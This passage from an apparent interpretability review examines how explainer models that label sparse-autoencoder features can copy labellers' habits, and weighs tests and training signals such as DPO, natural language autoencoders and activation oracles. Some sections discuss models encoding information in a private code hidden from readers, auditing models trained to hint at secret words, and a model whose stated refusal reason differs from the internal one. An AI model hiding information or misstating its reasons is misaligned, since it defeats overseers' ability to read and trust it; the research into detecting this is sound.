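They then tested the model on workers who were missing from the training data. On OpenBookQA, a science question dataset, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split for all five groups of workers they tried. To check whether some workers just wrote harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one worker's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. On two of the datasets, accuracy on that worker's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. Hard questions wouldn't have become easy so fast, so the model must have lacked exposure to that worker's habits. On the third dataset, which had 380 workers and over 400,000 examples, accuracy barely changed.

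The same check is useful for held-out concepts. If a few geography labels restore an explainer's score, the features were unfamiliar to it rather than inherently hard to describe.

One way to split the variation in twin explainers' descriptions into parts is to convert each description into a vector that represents its meaning and measure the squared distances between pairs. Each labeller's explainer needs at least two training runs to show how much descriptions vary by chance. Suppose the average squared distances are as follows.

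| Pair of descriptions | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Same feature, same labeller, separate training runs | 0.10 |
| Same feature, different labellers | 0.40 |
| Different features, same labeller, separate training runs | 1.00 |
| Different features, different labellers | 1.10 |

An average squared distance is twice the variance from whatever the two descriptions don't share. This gives four parts:

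- feature: (1.10 − 0.40)/2 = 0.35
- labeller: (1.10 − 1.00)/2 = 0.05
- labeller and feature together: (0.40 + 1.00 − 1.10 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10
- chance: 0.10/2 = 0.05

The feature accounts for 64% of the total of 0.55. The labeller's own part, 9%, covers habits that apply to every feature, such as starting with "references to". The combined part, 18%, covers habits that apply only to some features, such as calling cities "place names", and is where labeller imitation appears. An explainer that mostly falls back describes different features in similar ways, so its feature part is small.

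The experiment would take less compute if one explainer were trained on both sets of labels, with a tag in the prompt to identify the labeller. Changing the tag for the same feature would then show what the explainer has learned about each labeller. Geva and colleagues used workers' identities in a similar way.

Both versions count any habit that the two labellers share as part of the feature. Two language models that see the same exemplars and similar prompts may share many habits, and so may people. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted SAE features into categories and agreed on 84.2% of the features. Cohen's kappa was 0.79. It has the same form as the grounded share but uses chance agreement as its baseline. But both experts had seen the same suggestions from GPT-4o, and they had to choose one dominant category even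 when several applied. Kappa doesn't correct for agreement that comes from a common source. A better pair of labellers would be of different kinds, such as a person and a language model, or would work from different exemplars.

Neuronpedia now offers its own labels for an SAE that Goodfire had already labelled, so the data for a first attempt exist, but nobody seems to have trained the twins. Pepper and colleagues tested adapters trained on Llama Scope labels and adapters trained on Goodfire labels, using features from both sources. On average, the simple adapters' hit rate was 2.8 points higher on features from their own source than on features from the other. The gap was about 7 points for adapters with an added low-rank matrix. These gaps suggest that the source has some effect, but the adapters learned from different features as well as different labels, and the hit rate doesn't capture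 many differences in wording.

### Plant mistakes

Researchers can also detect imitation by putting known mistakes into the labels. They pick a class of features that clearly respond to one thing, such as city names, and give many of them the same wrong label. In a second class, such as features for months, they mislabel the same number of features but use a different, unrelated phrase for each. After retraining the explainer, they count how often each kind of mistake appears on new features from the two classes. They also train a control explainer on the original labels to measure how often the same phrases appear without the planted mistakes.

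If explainers learn the labeller's most likely phrase, they should reproduce a consistent mistake in the training labels but not scattered ones. The share of wrong labels at which an explainer adopts the mistake can also indicate how much it relies on imitation. If two labels compete for a class of features, an explainer that only imitates should switch to the wrong label once it makes up more than half of the training labels for that class, while one that also gives some weight to what it reads from the vector should switch at a higher share.

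The capitals that Pepper and colleagues planted applied to every feature and weren't a mistake about meaning. As the vector got stronger, they disappeared at a similar strength for most features (between 2.1 and 3.4 for 63% of them). A mistake planted only in city features should behave differently, because the explainer has to recognise a city before it can repeat the mistake. As the strength rises from a low value, default phrases should become rarer and the planted mistake more common. If this holds, varying the strength would be an easy way to tell whether an explainer is falling back on default phrases or imitating mistakes in its training labels.

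The test can underestimate imitation if the planted mistake is too strange. A language model may not readily call cities "musical instruments" but may readily call them "place names", which is closer to the mistakes that real labellers make. Slightly broad labels are therefore better for the test, provided that the original labels for that class were exact. The researcher also has to choose the class by checking activations, because choosing it by the existing labels would bring the conventions under study into the test.

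### One explainer, three tests

Suppose an explainer has a reference agreement of 70% on 1,000 held-out features, which would be a good result by published standards. The labeller wrote "technical terms" for 600 of these features. The other 400 are split evenly among ten specific kinds, with labels such as "city names" and "months". The explainer writes "technical terms" for all 600, and also for 30 of the 40 features of each specific kind. It gives the correct label for the remaining ten of each kind, so it matches 600 + 100 = 700 labels.

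An explainer trained without feature vectors serves as the baseline. It always writes "technical terms" and matches 600 labels, an agreement of 0.60. If S_max is 1, the grounded share is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25, so the explainer trained with vectors makes only a quarter of the possible improvement over the baseline. If the baseline instead came from giving that explainer another feature's vector, agreement would be about 54% and the share would rise to 0.34, which would make the explainer look better than it is.

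In the swap test, each feature labelled "technical terms" swaps descriptions with another that has the same label, so agreement stays at 100%. Each of the 400 specific features swaps with one of a different kind, and their agreement falls from 25% to zero. This lowers average agreement across all 1,000 features by ten points. For the 600 features labelled "technical terms", either the explainer didn't read them or the label is too vague to show that it did. Only a score based on activations could distinguish these two cases.

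The researcher plants mistakes in the training data by changing 60% of the city labels to "musical instruments" and giving 60% of the month features unrelated labels, then retrains the explainer. Of the 40 new city features, the retrained explainer labels 30 "technical terms" and ten "musical instruments". Of the 40 new month features, it labels 30 "technical terms" and ten "months".

The explainer evidently read only ten of the city features, and it repeated the planted mistake on all ten. Those ten are only 25% of the city features, so the count should leave out default descriptions, which would otherwise make the imitation look weak. This explainer falls back on default descriptions for three-quarters of the specific features and copies the labeller on the rest, and neither problem is visible in the 70%.

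### Check activations and interventions

The remaining test scores each description against the model instead of the existing labels. In McCann's data, the ten most common labels cover 39% of the features, so an explainer that produced only those ten could still have a respectable average score. To expose this, a researcher can use the existing labels to sort the features and report scores separately for those with common and rare labels. An explainer that falls back on common labels should score worst where labels are rare. For corpora with few exact repeats, the researcher would first have to group labels that mean the same thing.

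Whether this test detects imitation depends on the passages. If a feature for cities is labeled "place names", the test needs passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature, such as sentences about rivers. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) includes texts of this kind, although its task is the reverse, in which AI agents are given a concept and search 131,072 features for the one that best represents it. Each concept comes with texts that express it, unrelated texts, and texts easily confused with it, such as a discussion of the Portuguese language written in English. The benchmark also has prompts for testing how the feature changes the model's output.

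Researchers can use such texts to check whether the explainer and the labeller make the same mistakes. For example, an existing label might wrongly imply that a feature responds to rivers. If the explainer's descriptions also imply this, and do so more often than for similar features whose labels are exact, the explainer is probably imitating the label. However, some features may be confusing enough to mislead both the explainer and the labeller independently.

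Reliance on convention is better measured with several scores than with one. Puri and colleagues found that the 10% of neuron descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Another problem with simulation scores is that a simulator trained on the same labels as the explainer can compensate for the labeller's habits.

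High activation scores also don't prove that a feature matters to the model. McCann cites work by Heap and colleagues in which automatic labels scored about as well for SAEs trained on networks with random weights as for SAEs trained on normally trained networks. Changing a feature and observing the model's output helps test whether the feature matters. Paulo and colleagues found that scoring labels by the effects of such interventions accounted for some features that other scoring methods missed.

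*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports both kinds of score for a trained explainer of Llama features. The explainer scored 58.4 on a generation measure, against 33.9 for Neuronpedia's labels, and 68.0 against 49.0 on an input measure. Its lead was much smaller on an output measure, where it scored 76.0 against 69.3 (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.7 to 12.7 points). These scores are averages over features, so they can't show whether the explainer does worse on features with rare labels.

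### Which tests to run

The table shows how each test relates to the two failures. In the last column, "partly" means that researchers have run something close to the test on a feature explainer.

| Test | Quantity | Detects fallback? | Detects labeller imitation? | Run on a feature explainer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | Grounded share | Yes | No | Partly, by Meng and colleagues with a very weak vector |
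| Shuffle the labels | Real score minus shuffled score | Yes | No | None found |
| Swap descriptions | Drop on a feature with an equally common label | Yes | No | Partly, by Pepper and colleagues on Wikipedia topics |
| Hold out concepts | Drop compared with a random split | Yes, on unfamiliar concepts | Only if scores rise without the labels | Partly, by Pepper and colleagues across corpora |
| Compare two labellers | Variation due to feature, labeller and both | Yes, through a small feature part | Yes, unless the labellers share the habit | None found |
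| Plant mistakes | How often planted mistakes return | Yes, through default descriptions | Yes, for the planted kind | Partly, by Pepper and colleagues with capitals |
| Check activations and interventions | Scores by how common the label is | Yes | Yes, with confusable texts | Yes, but not by how common the label is |

Swapping descriptions, checking activations and the simpler ways of removing the feature need no retraining. The other tests each require training one or more new explainers, which takes a lot of compute for a large fine-tuned model but not for an adapter. Pepper and colleagues trained each adapter for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in four to six hours on one graphics card. At that speed, one run each for shuffled labels, held-out concepts and planted mistakes, plus two for the twins, would take 20 to 30 hours in total. The comparison of labellers requires repeated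 runs, which would add to this total.

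## Do other training signals avoid the problem?

Training on existing labels rewards an explainer for copying the labeller's habits as well as for describing what features mean. Researchers have tried rewarding other things instead: descriptions that activate the feature, text from which a second model can rebuild an activation, and correct predictions of text. These rewards depend on the subject model and not only on a labeller. But two of the main methods first train the explainer on existing descriptions, and the reward doesn't remove every habit it picks up from them.

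### Preferring descriptions that activate the feature

The explainer in *SAEExplainer* starts with ordinary label imitation. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B that they studied, the researchers fine-tuned it on Neuronpedia's labels for 20,000 features. Training then moved to 10,000 other features, whose labels it didn't use:

1. The explainer writes six candidate descriptions of a feature.
2. A separate language model writes four texts to fit each candidate.
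3. The subject model processes the texts, and the candidate's score is the strongest activation that any of the four produces.
4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred description. The rejected one is normally the best of those that score at least 15% lower.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on such pairs, makes the preferred description more probable relative to the rejected one.

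The researchers ran this loop twice, using the improved explainer to write the candidates for the second round. The rejected description is usually almost right, so the explainer gets practice in distinguishing accurate descriptions from merely plausible ones, which label imitation never provides.

After imitation alone, the explainer described one Llama feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written to fit this description activated the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. After one round of DPO, the description was "references to shipbuilding and naval history, particularly related to ship classes and their fates", and 80% of the texts written to fit it reached that level. After the second round, the description began "references to shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for ships of the Royal Navy", and all of the texts did.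 The descriptions became more exact, but they still began with "references to", a convention of the older labels.

The first round raised the explainer's input score by 20 points. This score is the share of features that activate more strongly on texts meant to activate them than on neutral texts. The explainer finished 19 points ahead of Neuronpedia's labels, so it seems that imitation alone left it about level with them and the reward produced the lead. GPT-5's labels for the same features are harder to beat. The explainer leads them in generation by four or six points, depending on which of the paper's two figures for GPT-5 is right.

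Both of these tests resemble the reward, since a model writes texts from the description and the feature's activation decides the score. The output score is more independent of the reward. The subject model writes three sets of texts, one while the researchers amplify the feature and one for each of two random features. A judge then uses the description to pick the set written with the feature amplified. Guessing would give 33%. The explainer did well on the Llama features, but scored only 38% on a middle layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, where labels by GPT-5 and Claude scored about the same.

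### What the activation reward misses

The reward uses the strongest of four activations, so broad descriptions can score well. In the invented example of the city feature, a model asked for texts about places named a city four times out of ten. At least one of four such texts would name a city 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). If every city name activated the feature equally, "place names" would tie with "city names" that often. Averaging the four activations would separate the labels more clearly, with an expected score of 0.4 for "place names" and 1 for "city names". Real activations vary, and four texts about cities are more likely to include a very high value than one, so the reward still favours the exact label, but less strongly than it could.

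The reward also doesn't penalise a description for being too narrow, so "mentions of Paris" would get full marks for the city feature. The researchers found signs of this on a Gemma model, where raising the number of candidates from two to ten steadily improved generation but lowered the output score. They describe this as a trade-off between maximising activation and preserving the feature's broader meaning.

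In another example, the explainer says a Llama feature responds to film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with three such titles activated the feature at 12.4, although the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia was 3.0. The paper treats this as confirmation that the explainer has gone beyond the existing labels. The high activation could equally mean that a text packed with triggers can push a feature outside its normal range. The published example has no sentence that uses "hates" outside a title, so it can't show whether the feature responds to film titles or just to the word.

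The starting labels matter most where the reward is indifferent. DPO comes from a more general problem, in which training maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. If π₀ is the starting explainer and π the best possible result, then for any two descriptions a and b of a feature

log π(a)/π(b) = log π₀(a)/π₀(b) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

When two descriptions earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was after imitation. If imitation gives "place names" a probability of 0.8 and "city names" 0.2, equal rewards leave the ratio at four to one. With β = 0.1, "city names" becomes more probable than "place names" only if its reward is higher by more than 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. Actual training may not reach this optimum, but the formula explains why "references to" survives. The phrase has little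 effect on what a model writes from the description, so the reward does little to remove it.

The explainer also still depends on having enough labels. With 15,000 Gemma features available, training it to imitate 10,000 labels and reusing the other 5,000 features in both rounds of DPO gave better results than training it to imitate 5,000 labels and using new features in each round.

The reward does reduce the habit of giving unrelated features similar labels. The researchers took 2,000 Llama features and selected the 10% of pairs whose directions were least alike. They then measured what share of these pairs were also among the 10% with the most similar descriptions. If the wording were unrelated to the directions, the share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for the trained explainer's descriptions. An explainer that mostly used stock phrases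 would be unlikely to get so low a figure, but one that imitated a labeller's systematic mistakes could, as long as the mistakes differed from one kind of feature to another.

### Searching for a label directly

Gradient descent can also search for a label without a trained explainer. The search starts with a few word positions, each containing a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. A scoring model, such as a simulator, uses these mixtures to predict the feature's activations. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the prediction error, and the search then replaces each mixture with the nearest real word. This method avoids an explainer's habits because it doesn't use an explainer, but it requires a separate search for every feature.

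The habits of the scoring model remain. A simulator trained on Neuronpedia's labels would lead the search towards the wording it knows best. The search can also find strings that happen to produce good predictions but that no person would understand. The natural remedy is to add a term for readability and maximise

S(y) + λ log p(y)

where S(y) is how well the label y predicts the activations and p(y) is its probability under an ordinary language model.

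How much convention returns depends on λ. Suppose that a jumble of city names and word fragments has a fit of 0.97 and a log-probability of −60, "city names" has 0.90 and −12, and "place names" has 0.80 and −11. With λ = 0, the jumble scores highest. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.37, 0.78 and 0.69, so "city names" scores highest. With λ = 0.2, "place names" scores highest, at −1.4 against −1.5 for "city names", because it is the more common phrase.

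MILAN subtracts the label prior because its captioning network has learned to assign higher probability to common descriptions. A gradient search has no such bias, so it needs an added prior to produce readable text. That prior can at least come from ordinary English instead of a label corpus, but vague phrases are common in both.

### Rebuilding an activation from text

Natural language autoencoders replace the label with a reconstruction test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation **h** from the subject model and writes a text z about it. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an estimate of **h**. The verbalizer's basic reward is

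r(**h**, z) = −‖**h** − reconstruction from z‖²

so a text earns more the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded texts more probable, while the reconstructor learns from the same texts by ordinary regression.

This reward doesn't require the text to be readable. Starting both models as copies of the subject model didn't work well, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

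Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with imitation too. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list the features a language model would be using at the end of each one. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. After fine-tuning alone, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%. A KL penalty, which limits how far the verbalizer drifts during reinforcement learning, also helps keep the text readable.

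Claude's lists, though not feature labels, are a language model's guesses from the text, made without seeing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the lists bring in unknown biases, and note that their style, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists to the end of training. The starting descriptions and the penalty keep the output readable by keeping it close to Claude's way of writing, which also preserves Claude's habits.

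To check for a private code, the researchers reworded the verbalizer's texts, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Translation should have destroyed any information encoded in odd word choices, but reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap didn't widen during training.

The texts contain a lot of invented content. Given a passage about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, a verbalizer mentioned a specific source that isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims stayed about as frequent throughout training. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy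 to use for checking individual claims.

### Which habits survive reconstruction?

The reconstruction reward penalises descriptions that lose information. Take two equally common activations, one for cities and one for rivers, represented by perpendicular vectors **c** and **r** of length 1. If the verbalizer writes "place names" for both, the reconstructor's best estimate is their average, and the squared error is

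‖**c** − (**c** + **r**)/2‖² = 0.5

If the explainer writes "city names" for one feature and "river names" for the other, the reconstructor can learn both vectors and the error is zero. Reconstruction error therefore discourages overly broad labels.

But the error is also zero if the verbalizer always swaps the two names, because the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's texts and can undo the swap. The error is still zero if the verbalizer writes "place names" for cities, as long as it uses a different phrase for rivers. Rewording the texts can't reveal either mistake. For example, "names of places" or its French translation would still lead the reconstructor to cities. The paraphrase test can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but not consistent misnaming that the two models have learned together.

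An independent experiment supports this distinction. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post from summer 2026, researchers retrained the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and altered the Claude-written descriptions used for initial training. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 of about 780 iterations. When they instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, the share of texts mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200.

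The researchers attribute this to the text's 150-token limit, since a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. The reward should remove other stock phrases for the same reason, so it offers some protection against repeating conventions.

False statements that vary with the input were much harder to remove. When the researchers had Claude write descriptions that were related to each text but false, the resulting autoencoder still reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one. But during reinforcement learning, the share of its claims that a Claude judge found plausible rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%, while the normal autoencoder's share fell from 21% to 7.6%.

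Accurate quotes may explain part of the result. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and these words seem to carry much of the information. An autoencoder that started only from Claude's statements about the ending explained 67% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal version. The false claims may therefore have been mostly padding that the reward didn't remove, rather than a shared code.

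The Qwen model is also small, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents in the original setup. They note that the version for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its thematic claims and 24% of its detailed claims plausible, although it reconstructed activations less well than theirs (61%).

A smaller problem appears when a verbalizer receives the decoder direction of an SAE feature, as Lin and Chanin propose. The descriptions in these models' training data always end with a statement about the last token of a text. A decoder direction doesn't come from a text and so has no last token, but the verbalizer writes the statement anyway. In an informal test on 45 features, a verbalizer for a Gemma model often gave the last token as "e.g.", whatever the feature. When the tester mixed each direction with an average activation from 100 ordinary sentences, the verbalizer usually replaced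 that phrase with something closer to the feature's meaning. The descriptions as a whole improved so little that the difference could be chance. Default phrases can evidently come from unfamiliar input as well as from common labels.

### Predicting text instead of descriptions

Other methods train on questions whose answers are already known. *Activation Oracles* combines three tasks, with about a million examples in total. In the first, a system prompt tells the subject model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about this from the model's activations. The second turns seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions. In the third, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens that came before or after them.

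This last task needs no labeller because the text supplies the answer. The oracle can't learn the habits of people or models that describe features from it, and a private code would be useless because the correct tokens are fixed. The oracle can still do fairly well by guessing what text usually looks like, which is another way of relying on a prior.

The method works well on questions unlike those it was trained on. Given models trained to hint at a secret word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat every other method tested, including methods that only ask the model questions. Adding more kinds of training data usually helped, but training on SAE features gave mixed results, and the researchers left that data out.

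That omission allows a rough test of how much feature labels contribute. *SAEExplainer* includes an activation oracle as a baseline on six sets of SAE features. If the researchers used the standard recipe, this oracle wasn't trained on any feature labels. Its generation scores were lower than those of Neuronpedia's older labels on all six sets, but only by 0.7 to 8 points, and its output scores were slightly higher on four. An explainer can apparently describe features nearly as well as Neuronpedia's labels without learning from them. Those labels are a low standard, though, and the explainer that started from them and then trained on activations did much better than both the labels and the oracle.

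Training explainers to answer questions introduces another problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for comparison, simply rewording a question changed scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked why the model had given an answer about electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers suggest that a question gives the oracle something plausible to build an answer around, which a verbalizer doesn't have. They trained their oracles on only one dataset of questions, so oracles trained on a broader mixture might do better.

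*Building Better Activation Oracles*, a June 2026 follow-up, also identifies problems with the standard recipe, both in the question-and-answer data and in the task of predicting nearby tokens. It repeats the concern that an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that. Its remedies include better conversations, text that the subject model wrote itself, activations from several layers and a stronger injected signal. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task that needs no labels, which would also do the most to keep labelling habits out.

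*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a bottleneck between the activation and the answer. An encoder learns 32,768 directions, called concepts, and at each token passes on only the 16 most active. A decoder, which starts as a copy of the subject model, receives only these concepts from the activations. The encoder and decoder learn together to predict the next 16 tokens of web text, and the decoder then learns to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user. On this task, the system did about as well as a decoder that received the full activations.

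The bottleneck makes answers easier to audit. When the subject model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was the user's safety, but the decoder's explanation was legal liability. The researchers could check that concepts with labels about liability were active.

But those labels come from the automatic pipeline that Choi and colleagues built for neurons, so that pipeline's conventions re-enter at the last step. In one example, a user asks about hormonal imbalances, and the subject model has been told indirectly that the user is male. Two of the relevant concepts have labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appears in the question. The decoder may be using these concepts as signs of a male user, while the labels describe only the words that activate the concepts most. Huang and colleagues' prediction loss never used the labels, so it gives no reason to expect the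 labels to match how the decoder uses the concepts.

### Comparing the signals

The table separates two ways an explainer can earn a reward without describing a feature accurately. It can write in a private code, which carries information that only the models involved can use, or it can follow a shared habit, which produces readable but wrong or vague text that still passes the check.

| Method | What training rewards | What checks the text | Private code? | Shared habit? |
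|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label imitation | The existing label | Nothing | No | Yes, directly |
| *SAEExplainer* | Strong activation by texts that fit the description | A separate model that writes the texts | Unlikely, though lists of trigger words score well | Yes, if a broad label ties with an exact one |
| Gradient search | Predicted activations that match the real ones | A readability term | Yes, if that term is weak | Yes, if the scoring model learned from labels |
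| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | An accurate rebuilt activation | Claude's starting descriptions and a penalty for drift | Yes, though paraphrasing found little sign of one | Yes, if the reconstructor learns it too |
| *Activation Oracles* | Known answers and nearby text | Answers fixed in advance | No | Yes, typical answers to typical questions |
| Huang and colleagues | Correct prediction of the next tokens | A limit of 16 concepts per token | Yes, until someone labels the concepts | Yes, in labels added afterwards |

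A training signal is less likely to catch a wrong description if the model that reads the description has trained alongside the one that writes it. A reconstructor that trains with the verbalizer can learn that "river names" means cities. The model that writes texts for SAEExplainer can't learn this, so it would write about rivers, the city feature would stay inactive, and the description would score poorly. Researchers could add a similar check to an autoencoder by having an outside model read some of its descriptions.

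Checking against activations also takes a manageable amount of compute. For models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, building the preference data took three to four hours per round on one graphics card, and each round of training took about an hour. Reinforcement learning for an autoencoder on a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on sixteen cards.

However, the activation reward can't help with a feature if none of the six candidates activates it strongly enough, because the loop then drops that feature from training. Features that rarely activate are the most likely to be dropped. The explainer's descriptions of dropped features depend on what it learned from other features and from the original labels.
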